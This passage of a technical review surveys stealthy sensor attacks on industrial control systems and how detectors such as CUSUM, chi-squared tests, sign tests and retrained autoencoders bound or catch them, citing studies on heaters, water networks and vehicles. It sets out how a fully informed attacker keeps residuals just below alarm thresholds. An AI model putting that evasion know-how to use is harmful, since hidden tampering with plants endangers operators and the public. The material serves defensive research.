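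Blakely did not optimise the disturbances against the detectors, so the recall figures don't estimate performance against an attacker who searches the same permitted range of disturbances for the least detectable one.

### The largest effect without an alarm

Control engineers have studied this stronger attacker by asking how far a plant can stray while every score stays at or below the threshold. They usually consider an estimator, such as a Kalman filter, that runs a model of the plant and corrects it with each new residual. The difference between the plant's true state and the estimate is the estimation error. A zero-alarm sequence is a series of altered readings that solves

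maximise |e| such that the score stays at or below τ at every sample

where e is the estimation error, or sometimes the deviation of the plant itself. The worst case assumes that the attacker controls every sensor and knows the model, the detector and the estimate. Such an attacker determines the whole residual, including its noise. The earlier CUSUM delays assumed that an attacker adds a shift to noisy residuals, so that an alarm eventually comes even if only by chance. Here it never comes.

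For a plant with one state and one sensor, the error then follows

e(t + 1) = F·e(t) − L·a(t) + disturbance

where a is the residual that the attacker has chosen, L is the estimator's gain and F is the share of a deviation that remains after one step. In normal operation, an error in the estimate shows up in the next residual and the estimator corrects it. Under attack this correction stops, so the error fades only as fast as the plant itself settles. If the detector permits residuals up to a_max and F is between 0 and 1, the attacker's contribution to the error cannot exceed

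L·a_max / (1 − F)

With F = 0.9, L = 0.3 and a limit of 3 noise units on each residual, the bound is 9 noise units. A plant that settles faster, with F = 0.5, would have a bound of 1.8 noise units.

If F is greater than 1, a small error grows by itself without bound. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, point out that zero-alarm sequences can destabilise such a system with either of their two detectors. In this example the error is also unbounded at F = 1, because a constant residual adds the same amount to it at every step. A tank drained by a pump at a fixed rate is close to this case, since nothing brings its level back after a disturbance and only the size of the tank would limit the error.

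### Why memory usually reduces the effect

For one sensor, a chi-squared test is a limit on the size of each residual. A limit of 3 noise units gives a false alarm about every 370 samples, and the CUSUM described earlier, with slack k = 0.5 and threshold h = 5, gives one about every 465. An attacker can keep the residual at 3 indefinitely under the chi-squared test, but CUSUM adds 2.5 to its sum each time and raises an alarm after two samples. Over N samples without an alarm, the residuals can add up to at most 3N under the chi-squared test and h + kN under CUSUM.

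| Samples | Largest hidden total, chi-squared test | Largest hidden total, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 300 | 55 |

CUSUM is the weaker of the two against a single large jump, which is one reason to run both, but it is much stricter over longer periods. In the plant with F = 0.9 and L = 0.3, CUSUM limits the lasting error to 1.5 noise units instead of 9. An attacker could briefly raise the error to about 3 by using up the whole threshold in one step.

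Murguia and Ruths analysed a multi-sensor CUSUM that adds up chi-squared scores and subtracts a slack b. The slack has to exceed the number of sensors so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate. In the long run, an attacker can keep the chi-squared score at b without raising an alarm. Under a memoryless test with threshold α, the attacker can keep it at α. The error the attacker can cause grows with the square root of the score, so the bound on that error is √(α/b) times as large under the memoryless test as under CUSUM.

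With two sensors and the smallest possible slack, this ratio is 1.5 at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 2.1 at 1%. Murguia and Ruths describe the advantage as at least twofold over that range, which is slightly more than their formula gives. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, a false-alarm rate of 2% and a slack of 6, the ratio was only 1.28. Reducing the slack to 3.15 would have raised it to about 1.8, but would have required a higher threshold to keep the false-alarm rate the same.

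CUSUM also has a practical advantage, because an attacker must know the current value of the running sum to use the whole threshold without crossing it. That sum depends on all the readings since the last reset, and the detector doesn't send it over the network. An attacker who doesn't know the sum can still avoid an alarm by keeping every score at or below b, which gives the same long-run bound but gives up the larger jump.

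Umsonst (2019), in *Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, compared the two detectors and a moving average on simulations of two laboratory processes, one with three water tanks and one with four. The moving average gives the newest residual a weight β and past residuals the rest. For each average time between false alarms up to 1,500 samples, Umsonst calculated the largest deviation an attacker could cause in 100 samples without an alarm.

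The chi-squared test allowed the largest deviation on both processes, and a moving average with β = 0.2 or 0.4 allowed the smallest. CUSUM, with a slack of 4 for two sensors, fell between them. The deviation it allowed grew only slowly as false alarms became rarer, and Umsonst expected it to do better than the moving average with β = 0.4 at longer times between false alarms. A moving average with β = 0.8 has little memory and mostly did worse than CUSUM.

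CUSUM's memory doesn't help if the test is poorly tuned. Umsonst warns that a slack of 15 might make CUSUM worse than the memoryless chi-squared test. With two sensors, the chi-squared threshold reaches 15 only when false alarms are about 1,800 samples apart. If they are closer together, the chi-squared test would allow a smaller lasting residual than CUSUM with that slack.

### How much a lower threshold would buy

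Umsonst also proved that, for a broad class of detectors, the worst hidden effect never falls as false alarms become rarer. An operator can therefore reduce the effect only by accepting more false alarms or by changing something other than the false-alarm rate. For a chi-squared test on two sensors, the threshold is 2 log γ, where γ is the average time between false alarms, and the hidden effect is proportional to the square root of the threshold.

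| Average samples between false alarms | Chi-squared threshold | Largest hidden residual | False alarms a day at 30-second decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

Allowing 29 false alarms a day instead of three reduces the largest hidden effect by only 18%. At a γ of 1,000, replacing the chi-squared test with a CUSUM whose slack is 4 would reduce the lasting residual by 46%, from 3.7 to 2, without adding false alarms.

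Umsonst treats the choice of γ as a game in which the operator moves first and the attacker responds with the most damaging hidden attack. The operator chooses γ to minimise the combined cost of investigating false alarms and of that attack. In the chi-squared case, the hidden effect rises so slowly with γ that frequent alarms are worthwhile only when investigating them is cheap or the attack would be very expensive. The method is hard to apply because it needs the attack's cost and probability, and few operators could put a number on either.

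### Two heaters on a desk

In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) tested the theory on a small teaching device with two heaters and two temperature sensors. A controller held both heaters near 40 °C. The attacker knew the models of the plant, controller and detector, and could alter both sensor readings. The attacker looked for the changes that would raise a temperature the most over half an hour without triggering an alarm.

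Both detectors were tuned to give one false alarm every 20 samples on average, assuming Gaussian residuals. The table shows the rise in the hotter heater's average temperature.

| Detector | Predicted rise | Measured rise | Alarms during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16.8 °C | about 18 °C | None |
| Moving average, β = 0.2 | 4.8 °C | 3.6 °C | None |

The predicted ratio of 3.5 follows from the thresholds. The chi-squared test had a threshold of 5.99, so the attacker could hold the residual at √5.99, or about 2.4 noise units. When the residual is constant, the moving average's score settles at nine times the squared residual, so its threshold of 4.39 limited the residual to 0.7 noise units. The measured ratio was closer to five, partly because the plant isn't exactly linear.

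One false alarm every 20 samples would mean 4,320 a day at the experiment's rate of one reading a second. Allowing only 0.1% false alarms would raise the chi-squared test's threshold to 13.8, and the linear model would then predict a hidden rise of about 25 °C. A realistic alarm budget would therefore make the largest hidden rise greater than in the experiment. The equal false-alarm rates hold only in theory, because the real residuals were not Gaussian.

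During the main attack, the score settled at the threshold and stayed almost constant, since the optimisation required only that it not exceed the threshold. No alarm sounded, but the flat score would have been obvious on a plot. A second test for scores that vary too little would catch this sequence, as well as the constant pressure readings that hid the BATADAL attacks. An attacker who also had to imitate normal variation would have less room to alter the data, because normal scores are mostly far below the threshold.

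### When the attacker's knowledge is slightly wrong

To set the residual exactly, the attacker has to know the estimator's prediction at each moment. In the first tests, the attacker could work this out almost perfectly. Umsonst and Sandberg then used a controller with integral action, which adds up past errors to remove any lasting offset. The effect of past errors on such a controller's internal state doesn't fade, and the attacker's estimate of that state had not converged after half an hour.

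The remaining error was large enough for the moving-average detector to raise alarms soon after the attacker began altering the readings, and repeatedly during the main attack. But the temperature rose by about 14 °C, far more than under the first controller, because integral action kept increasing the heater power in response to the false readings. Integral action made the attack easier to detect but more damaging if nobody acted on the alarms.

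Adding a little random noise inside the first controller had a similar effect on detection. The attacker knew the noise's distribution but not its values. The chi-squared score averaged 6.34 during the attack instead of staying at the threshold of 5.99, and an alarm came almost immediately. The temperature still rose by about 18 °C because the attack continued after the alarm in this experiment.

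The detector raised these alarms easily because the attacker aimed exactly at the threshold. The unknown noise added only about 0.35 to the average score, so an attacker who accepted a smaller effect might have stayed hidden longer. The tests also used one device and an unusually low threshold. They are good evidence that a worst-case attack can't tolerate any error, but they don't show how much error a more cautious attack could tolerate.

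### When a hidden attack is harmless

The bounds suggest that a well-designed plant can be safe from attacks that raise no alarm. To stay hidden, an attack must keep the residuals within the detector's limits, which also limits the error it can cause through the plant and estimator. If the largest such error is within the plant's safety margin, the attack does no harm. Kravchik and Shabtai reached a similar conclusion from the SWaT data, where altered readings that evaded their detectors could no longer cause the intended damage.

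*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition, which an engineer can check in advance, under which a hidden attack can't push the estimation error above its maximum in normal operation. The paper assumes that disturbances and sensor errors never exceed known limits. If the condition holds, a controller that already allows for the normal error needs no extra protection. The condition covers any attack that stays below the detection threshold, however the attacker chooses the readings.

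Suppose a plant's deviations fade at a rate of 1 per minute, disturbances push it by up to 1 unit per minute, the sensor is wrong by up to 0.2 units, and the estimator's gain is 1. In normal operation, the estimation error can reach (1 + 0.2)/(1 + 1) = 0.6 units and the residual can reach 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 units, so a threshold of 0.8 never gives a false alarm. An attacker who keeps the residual within that threshold can raise the estimation error to (1 + 0.8)/1 = 1.8 units, three times the normal limit.

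The attacker's share of this error is proportional to the threshold. Halving the threshold to 0.4 reduces the total error to 1.4 but introduces false alarms. Stafström and colleagues prove that when the threshold is high enough to avoid all false alarms, the error limit they calculate under attack is at least as high as the normal limit, and they expect the two to be equal only rarely. In normal operation, the disturbance that causes the largest error is usually not the one that causes the largest residual. An attacker can choose the residual separately, and so combine the largest residual with the disturbance that causes the largest error.

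In the example, even a threshold near zero would leave an error of 1 unit. An attacker who keeps the residual at zero deprives the estimator of all information from the sensor, so the estimator makes the same errors as a model running with no sensor. The guarantee can therefore hold only where the sensors don't reduce the worst-case error. In most plants, a hidden attack can push the error above its normal level, and whether it does harm depends on how much extra margin the plant has.

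That margin may be missing where a controller uses the error limit directly. Stafström and colleagues simulate a safety filter, which overrides commands that would take a system into a dangerous state. A hidden sensor attack can deactivate the filter if it can cause a larger error than the filter allows for. If the plant is unstable without a controller, the hidden error has no limit, so it can always exceed that allowance.

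Some attackers can also cause alarms without being detected, for example in a control room that already expects three false alarms a day. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) compares zero-alarm attacks with "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms at the detector's normal rate, using a chi-squared test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The deviations had tight bounds under zero-alarm attacks but could be arbitrarily large under hidden ones. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) adds that hidden attacks can cause such large deviations unless the operator uses further detection methods.

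The weakness arises because the test records whether a score exceeded the threshold, but not by how much. If the number of alarms stays at its usual level, one of them can therefore hide a residual of any size. An operator who looks at the scores would have a good chance of noticing a large one. With two sensors and Gaussian noise, a false alarm exceeds the chi-squared threshold by 2 on average, and only about one in 150 exceeds it by more than 10. An operator who has stopped investigating alarms would miss the residual however large it was.

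The argument also depends on the false readings causing the damage. An attacker who changes the process separately and falsifies only what the monitoring system receives, as in Erba and colleagues' experiments, doesn't need a large estimation error in the controller. In the extreme case, the attacker fully knows the system and controls both sensors and actuators. Anand and colleagues describe this attack as provably undetectable. The attacker removes the effect of their own commands from the readings, so the detector receives what it would have received without the attack, and no threshold limits the damage.

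Such an attack needs an accurate model. Suppose an attacker raises the level of a tank by 100 cm using a model that is wrong by 5%. The altered readings leave about 5 cm unexplained, before the estimator absorbs any of it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 cm would soon trigger an alarm. The attacker could raise the level by only about 10 cm while keeping the unexplained part within the slack.

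## Ways to make small perturbations easier to detect

An attacker has to pass every test the operator runs to stay hidden, so the operator can add tests that cover what the present ones miss. The operator can also retrain the model so that an attacker needs a larger perturbation. Researchers have tried both, but they tested most of these remedies only on attackers who didn't know about them. Those results are weak evidence that the remedies work, because Carlini and Wagner easily bypassed ten image detectors once they took each detector into account.

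### Adding up an autoencoder's errors

A detector that judges each reconstruction error alone ignores the evidence in a long series of slightly raised errors. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, apply CUSUM to the errors themselves. Their detector learns the error's mean μ and variance σ² from normal data. Each new error e then contributes

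φ(t) = (e(t) − μ)² − σ²

and the detector adds up the contributions, less a slack c:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + φ(t) − c), with an alarm when W(t) ≥ h

φ averages zero on normal data. After a change, it averages the increase in the error's variance plus the squared shift in the error's mean.

The detector first clips each error at a limit C, the value that 5% of normal errors exceed. Clipping stops a brief spike from causing an alarm by itself. It also limits each step of the sum, so setting the threshold to h = 2C⁴ log γ / c guarantees an average of at least γ samples between false alarms, even when the distribution of the errors is unknown. The drawback is that an error far above C counts no more than one equal to C.

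In one test, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos followed 50 steps of real, benign network traffic with 150 steps of a recorded attack. Over 1,000 such episodes, the detector caught every attack, with a mean delay of 18.52 steps. It raised an alarm before the attack began in 1.2% of episodes, or about once every 4,200 benign steps. At one reading a second, that is about 21 false alarms a day. Without the autoencoder, the same procedure applied to the overall size of the raw data missed more than 99% of the changes.

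None of the tests used adversarially optimised data. The other changes tested were a sudden manoeuvre by a tracked target and a switch from one chaotic system to another.

Small persistent perturbations are harder for this detector to find because φ squares the deviation. If the mean error rises by a tenth of its standard deviation, φ rises by only a hundredth of the variance. With roughly Gaussian errors, CUSUM would then need about 200 times as many samples as it would if it added up the errors directly. Squaring slows detection less when the shift is larger. In the example with 100 sensors and ten components, where a perturbation raised the mean error from 90 to 99, squaring would make detection take a little over twice as long.

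An attacker who knows the detector can also keep the sum from rising by keeping each error within √(σ² + c) of its normal mean. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos warn that the method can miss changes that lower the error, as concealment attacks aim to do.

The published settings are also hard to reconcile with the results. For γ = 5,000 and errors between 0 and C, the formula for h implies a delay of at least 68 steps for any C. The tracking experiment used that γ but had an average delay of 20.5 steps, so its threshold was presumably lower than the guarantee requires. In addition, c is 0.4C in every experiment, although c is compared with squared errors and C with errors, so changing the units changes the detector.

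### Setting the slack by the time available

A car 50 metres from an obstacle needs a faster alarm than one 200 metres away. *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Akowuah and Kong, 2021) describes a detector that adjusts CUSUM's slack, which the paper calls the drift parameter, to the time available. The detector uses the fastest change recorded on each sensor to calculate how soon the current reading could reach an unsafe value, then looks up a slack that should give an alarm before that deadline. A smaller slack shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

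The experiments used two and a half hours of real driving data, a neural network to predict the readings, and simulated ten-second attacks. The table shows the detection delay in seconds.

| Simulated attack | Slack 0.2 | Slack 0.5 | Slack 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.40 |
| Reading fixed at one value | 1.31 | 1.98 | 3.13 |
| Gradual change | 1.57 | 2.09 | 2.56 |
| True and false readings in turn | 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.54 |
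| Readings delayed by ten seconds | 2.21 | 2.48 | 2.76 |
| Replay | 0.42 | 2.24 | 4.63 |

The detector missed none of these attacks at any slack from 0.2 to 0.8. But the lookup depends on the attacks used to build it, because slack affects the delay for some attacks much more than others. Raising the slack from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the delay 11 times longer for a replay, but only a quarter longer for late readings. Akowuah and Kong write that a slack of up to 0.25 meets a one-second deadline against the gradual change, but they measured a delay of 1.57 seconds at 0.2.

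They assume that the attacker knows nothing about the detector, and accept that an attack that stays below the threshold could go undetected. A smaller slack would still help against an attacker who knows the detector, because it limits the residual that the attacker can sustain when the safety margin is thin. However, the detector calculates the deadline from the same readings that the attacker may have altered. If the attacker makes the speed reading too low, the car seems further from danger than it is, and the detector may choose a larger slack. To prevent this, an operator would need to calculate the deadline from a sensor that the attacker can't reach.

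### Signs and patterns

A CUSUM that adds up the absolute values of the residuals can't distinguish a residual that is always positive from one that keeps changing sign. In normal operation, Gaussian residuals have an average absolute value of about 0.8 standard deviations. If an attacker holds the residual at +0.8 and the CUSUM uses a slack of 1.1, the sum falls by 0.3 at every sample until it reaches zero, and the CUSUM never raises an alarm.

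*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) applies two tests for such regularities to the last 100 residuals. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the residuals by absolute value, from 1 to 100, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. In normal operation this total averages 2,525, and at a 5% false-alarm rate the test accepts totals from about 1,955 to 3,095. A runs test counts the stretches in which the residuals keep rising or keep falling. A hundred random residuals have about 66 such runs on average, and the test accepts between 58 and 73.

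In a simulation, two attacks targeted a ground vehicle's speed sensor. One gave the residuals a nonzero mean and a smaller variance. The other made the residuals repeatedly rise three times and then fall once, which produces only about 50 runs. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm when tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Residuals | Signed-rank test | Runs test | Limit on each residual | CUSUM on absolute values |
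|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Nonzero mean, smaller variance | 99.8% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Repeating pattern | 3.8% | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In an experiment, both kinds of attack led a real vehicle into a forbidden area. The limit on each residual gave no warning, but the randomness test for each kind of attack raised alarms more often.

The CUSUM result is due more to taking absolute values than to CUSUM itself. With separate sums for upward and downward shifts and k = 0.5, a residual held at +0.8 adds 0.3 per sample to the upward sum, which reaches a threshold of 5 after 17 samples.

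Bonczek and colleagues also calculated what an attacker who knows the tests could do. The attacker's best plan is to put some residuals at the detector's limit and keep the rest just below zero. Those just below zero get the lowest ranks, so in a long window they must make up about 71% of all residuals to balance the 29% at the limit. With a limit of 3 noise units, this lowers the largest average residual from 3 to about 0.9.

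That is a real reduction, but a signed CUSUM with k = 0.5 already limits the long-run average to 0.5. Adding the signed-rank test wouldn't lower that limit, because the attacker could put 29% of the residuals at about 1.7 and the rest just below zero, which also averages 0.5. The signed-rank test's main advantage is that it doesn't require an estimate of the noise level, as long as the noise is symmetric and independent from sample to sample.

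*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) presents CUSIGN, a detector that counts signs without storing a window of residuals. CUSIGN checks whether each chi-squared score is above or below its median on normal data. One counter goes up by one when the score is above the median and down by one when it is below, but never drops below zero. When the counter reaches 2, it registers an event and restarts. A second counter does the reverse. On normal data, each counter registers an event every six samples on average. CUSIGN flags a possible attack when a running estimate of that rate leaves the range from 0.10 to 0.23.

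In simulation, CUSIGN detected a small constant residual and one that alternated between a positive and a negative value, while a CUSUM on the same scores detected neither. CUSIGN probably detected both because the scores had become too small too often. Bonczek and Bezzo present the alternating case as the detection of a pattern, but the chi-squared score squares the residual, so it is the same for both signs and CUSIGN should respond to both attacks in the same way. Detecting such scores is still useful, because other detectors had trouble when scores were unnaturally small or steady, as with the constant pressure readings in BATADAL and the attack on the two heaters.

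CUSIGN ignores how far a score is from the median, so an attacker could enlarge the scores already above it. Bonczek and Bezzo therefore run CUSIGN alongside CUSUM.

### Where the error falls

A perturbation may leave the total reconstruction error normal but concentrate it in a few channels. The main detector in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* checks for this in network traffic. It calculates what share of the error comes from packet timing, the only feature the simulated attacker alters, and raises an alarm when that share reaches 16%. It missed 111 of 39,058 altered windows and raised two false alarms on 39,058 clean ones.

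These figures overstate how well the detector would work in general, because it was built for one known attack. An attacker who altered other features might evade it, and it was tested only against an attacker unaware of it. The perturbation was also large, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector was scored on altered data that had not yet been converted back into real packets, and that conversion rounded the times to whole microseconds, which largely undid the evasion. On sensor data, a similar test would have to monitor every group of channels, and each group would add false alarms.

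### Training the autoencoder to ignore perturbations

Instead of adding a test, an operator can retrain the model. In 2024, Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, tried two methods on an autoencoder for the BATADAL water network. In adversarial training, they perturbed each normal sample X along the model's gradients to get X*, then trained the network to minimise

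‖X − A(X*)‖² + λ‖E(X*) − E(X)‖²

Here A is the whole autoencoder, E is its encoder and λ is a weight. The network learns to rebuild the original from the altered version. If it succeeds, the reconstruction leaves out the perturbation, which stays in the residual where the detector can find it. Sensitivity training needs less computation. It adds random noise and penalises any change this causes in the bottleneck values.

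The attacker knew each retrained model completely and used gradients to lower the reconstruction error of 407 attack samples, with no limit on the size of the change. The table shows the share of samples that the attacker failed to hide. It also shows the average length of the successful changes, divided by the number of features the attacker could alter. Each cell lists results for the original model, the model after adversarial training, and the model after sensitivity training, in that order.

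| Features the attacker could alter | Samples not hidden | Average change per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 51 (all) | 22.7% / 18.3% / 22.0% | 0.0123 / 0.0215 / 0.0087 |
| 37 | 24.7% / 18.8% / 21.5% | 0.0114 / 0.0082 / 0.0097 |
| 25 | 26.7% / 22.5% / 25.7% | 0.0069 / 0.0107 / 0.0104 |
| 13 | 42.1% / 44.3% / 39.1% | 0.0018 / 0.0210 / 0.0022 |
| 1 | 60.9% / 58.2% / 61.3% | practically zero for all three |

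When the attacker could alter every feature, adversarial training increased the average change by 75%, but the attacker also hid more samples. It improved both measures only with 13 features, where the average change became almost 12 times larger. With 37 features, adversarial training and sensitivity training each made both measures worse. Sensitivity training increased the average change by half with 25 features, but otherwise helped little.

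Neither method lowered the F1 score much on unaltered data. The score was 0.668 for the original model, 0.678 after adversarial training and 0.656 after sensitivity training. Flatscher and colleagues attribute these differences to chance.

The average change is a poor measure of robustness because it covers only the samples the attacker managed to hide. For the original model, the total length of the change falls from 0.63 with 51 features to 0.02 with 13. Losing access to features can't make a given sample easier to hide, so the average must fall because the difficult samples drop out. With one feature, the average change is smaller than a single step of the search, so the hidden samples had probably passed as normal before the attacker changed them. The original detector therefore seems to have caught about 61% of the attack samples, and an attacker with full knowledge reduced this to 23%.

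The results may be weak because the noise and steps used in training were so small. The noise in sensitivity training had a standard deviation of 0.000015, while a successful change to all 51 features typically moved each one by about 0.09, roughly 6,000 times as much. The steps in adversarial training were even smaller, at 0.0000007. An automatic search chose both settings.

### Hardening a fault classifier

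Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, trained models on data from the Tennessee Eastman process with much larger perturbations. The models are classifiers, not anomaly detectors, and learn from labelled examples to name one of 28 faults or report normal operation. Their accuracy falls when they label one fault as another, but an operator would still get an alarm, so the results don't measure how well an attack hides a fault.

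The table shows the accuracy of the simplest of three networks after a gradient-sign step of size ε, measured in standard deviations of each sensor. Without an attack or a defence, the network's accuracy was 89%.

| Defence | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.09 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 49% | 46% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 77% | 74% |
| Quantisation | 82% | 52% | 19% |
| Distillation | 89% | 88% | 88% |
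| Adversarial training with quantisation | 83% | 84% | 84% |

Random changes of ±0.015 left the undefended network's accuracy at 89%, but random changes of ±0.30 reduced it to 50%, almost as much as the gradient-sign step did. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters most when the perturbation is small.

Distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first, which hides the gradient that the attack follows. Two other search methods still defeated it, although it looks like the best defence in the table.

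Adversarial training on PGD perturbations of many sizes gave a convolutional network broader protection, but reduced its accuracy on clean data from 90% to 77%. Training only on gradient-sign steps of 0.1 kept accuracy at 90%, but didn't protect the network against steps of 0.05 or 0.2.

Quantisation rounds each reading to one of a fixed number of levels, in the hope that small changes will disappear. With 32 levels, the convolutional network's accuracy on clean data fell to 82%. If the levels cover eight standard deviations, they are about 0.25 standard deviations apart. A change of 0.015 leaves about 94% of readings on the same level but moves the other 6% by the full 0.25. The average change is still 0.015, so rounding gives less protection than it appears to when a model adds up many readings.

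Pozdnyakov and colleagues combined adversarial training with quantisation to 256 levels and kept 89% accuracy on clean data. The combined defence resisted most of their attacks but remained weak against PGD with a large ε. Against the single-step attack, it did slightly better at ε = 0.30 than at ε = 0.015. A larger ε can't weaken the best possible attack, so the single-step method evidently did not find it.

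### Several detectors, one false-alarm budget

Combining detectors works best when passing one test makes another harder to pass. Suppose an attacker has complete control of a residual monitored by a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The attacker can hold the residual at 0.5 without ever causing an alarm. If a second test checks that the residuals vary as much as usual, the attacker has to add realistic noise, which will sometimes push the sum over the threshold. With a mean shift of 0.5, this takes 38 samples on average. The attacker could arrange the noise so that high values never follow one another closely, but a runs test might then detect too many reversals.

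Rule checks on actuators, tests on consecutive differences and classifiers trained on altered data can also help, because each restricts perturbations in ways that a limit on the total error does not. A second detector that measures much the same quantity adds little.

In theory, dividing one false-alarm budget among several detectors, as with the parallel CUSUMs described earlier, makes each detector only slightly less sensitive. With three detectors, a CUSUM takes about two samples longer to detect a shift of one noise unit, and a threshold on single residuals with a total budget of 0.1% rises from 3.3 to 3.6 noise units.

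The calculation assumes that the thresholds keep their false-alarm rates on new data. When a plant's normal behaviour changes, detectors trained on the same old data may all start alarming together, so adding more of them produces more alarms but no more information. Four of the five detectors that Shi and colleagues tested on SWaT alarmed together in this way.

None of these studies tested an attacker who optimised a perturbation against CUSUM, a sign test and a retrained autoencoder together, so the size of the benefit from combining them is unknown. An operator could reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their false alarms were independent, both would flag only one normal sample in 10,000. However, an attacker would have to fool only one of them to avoid detection.
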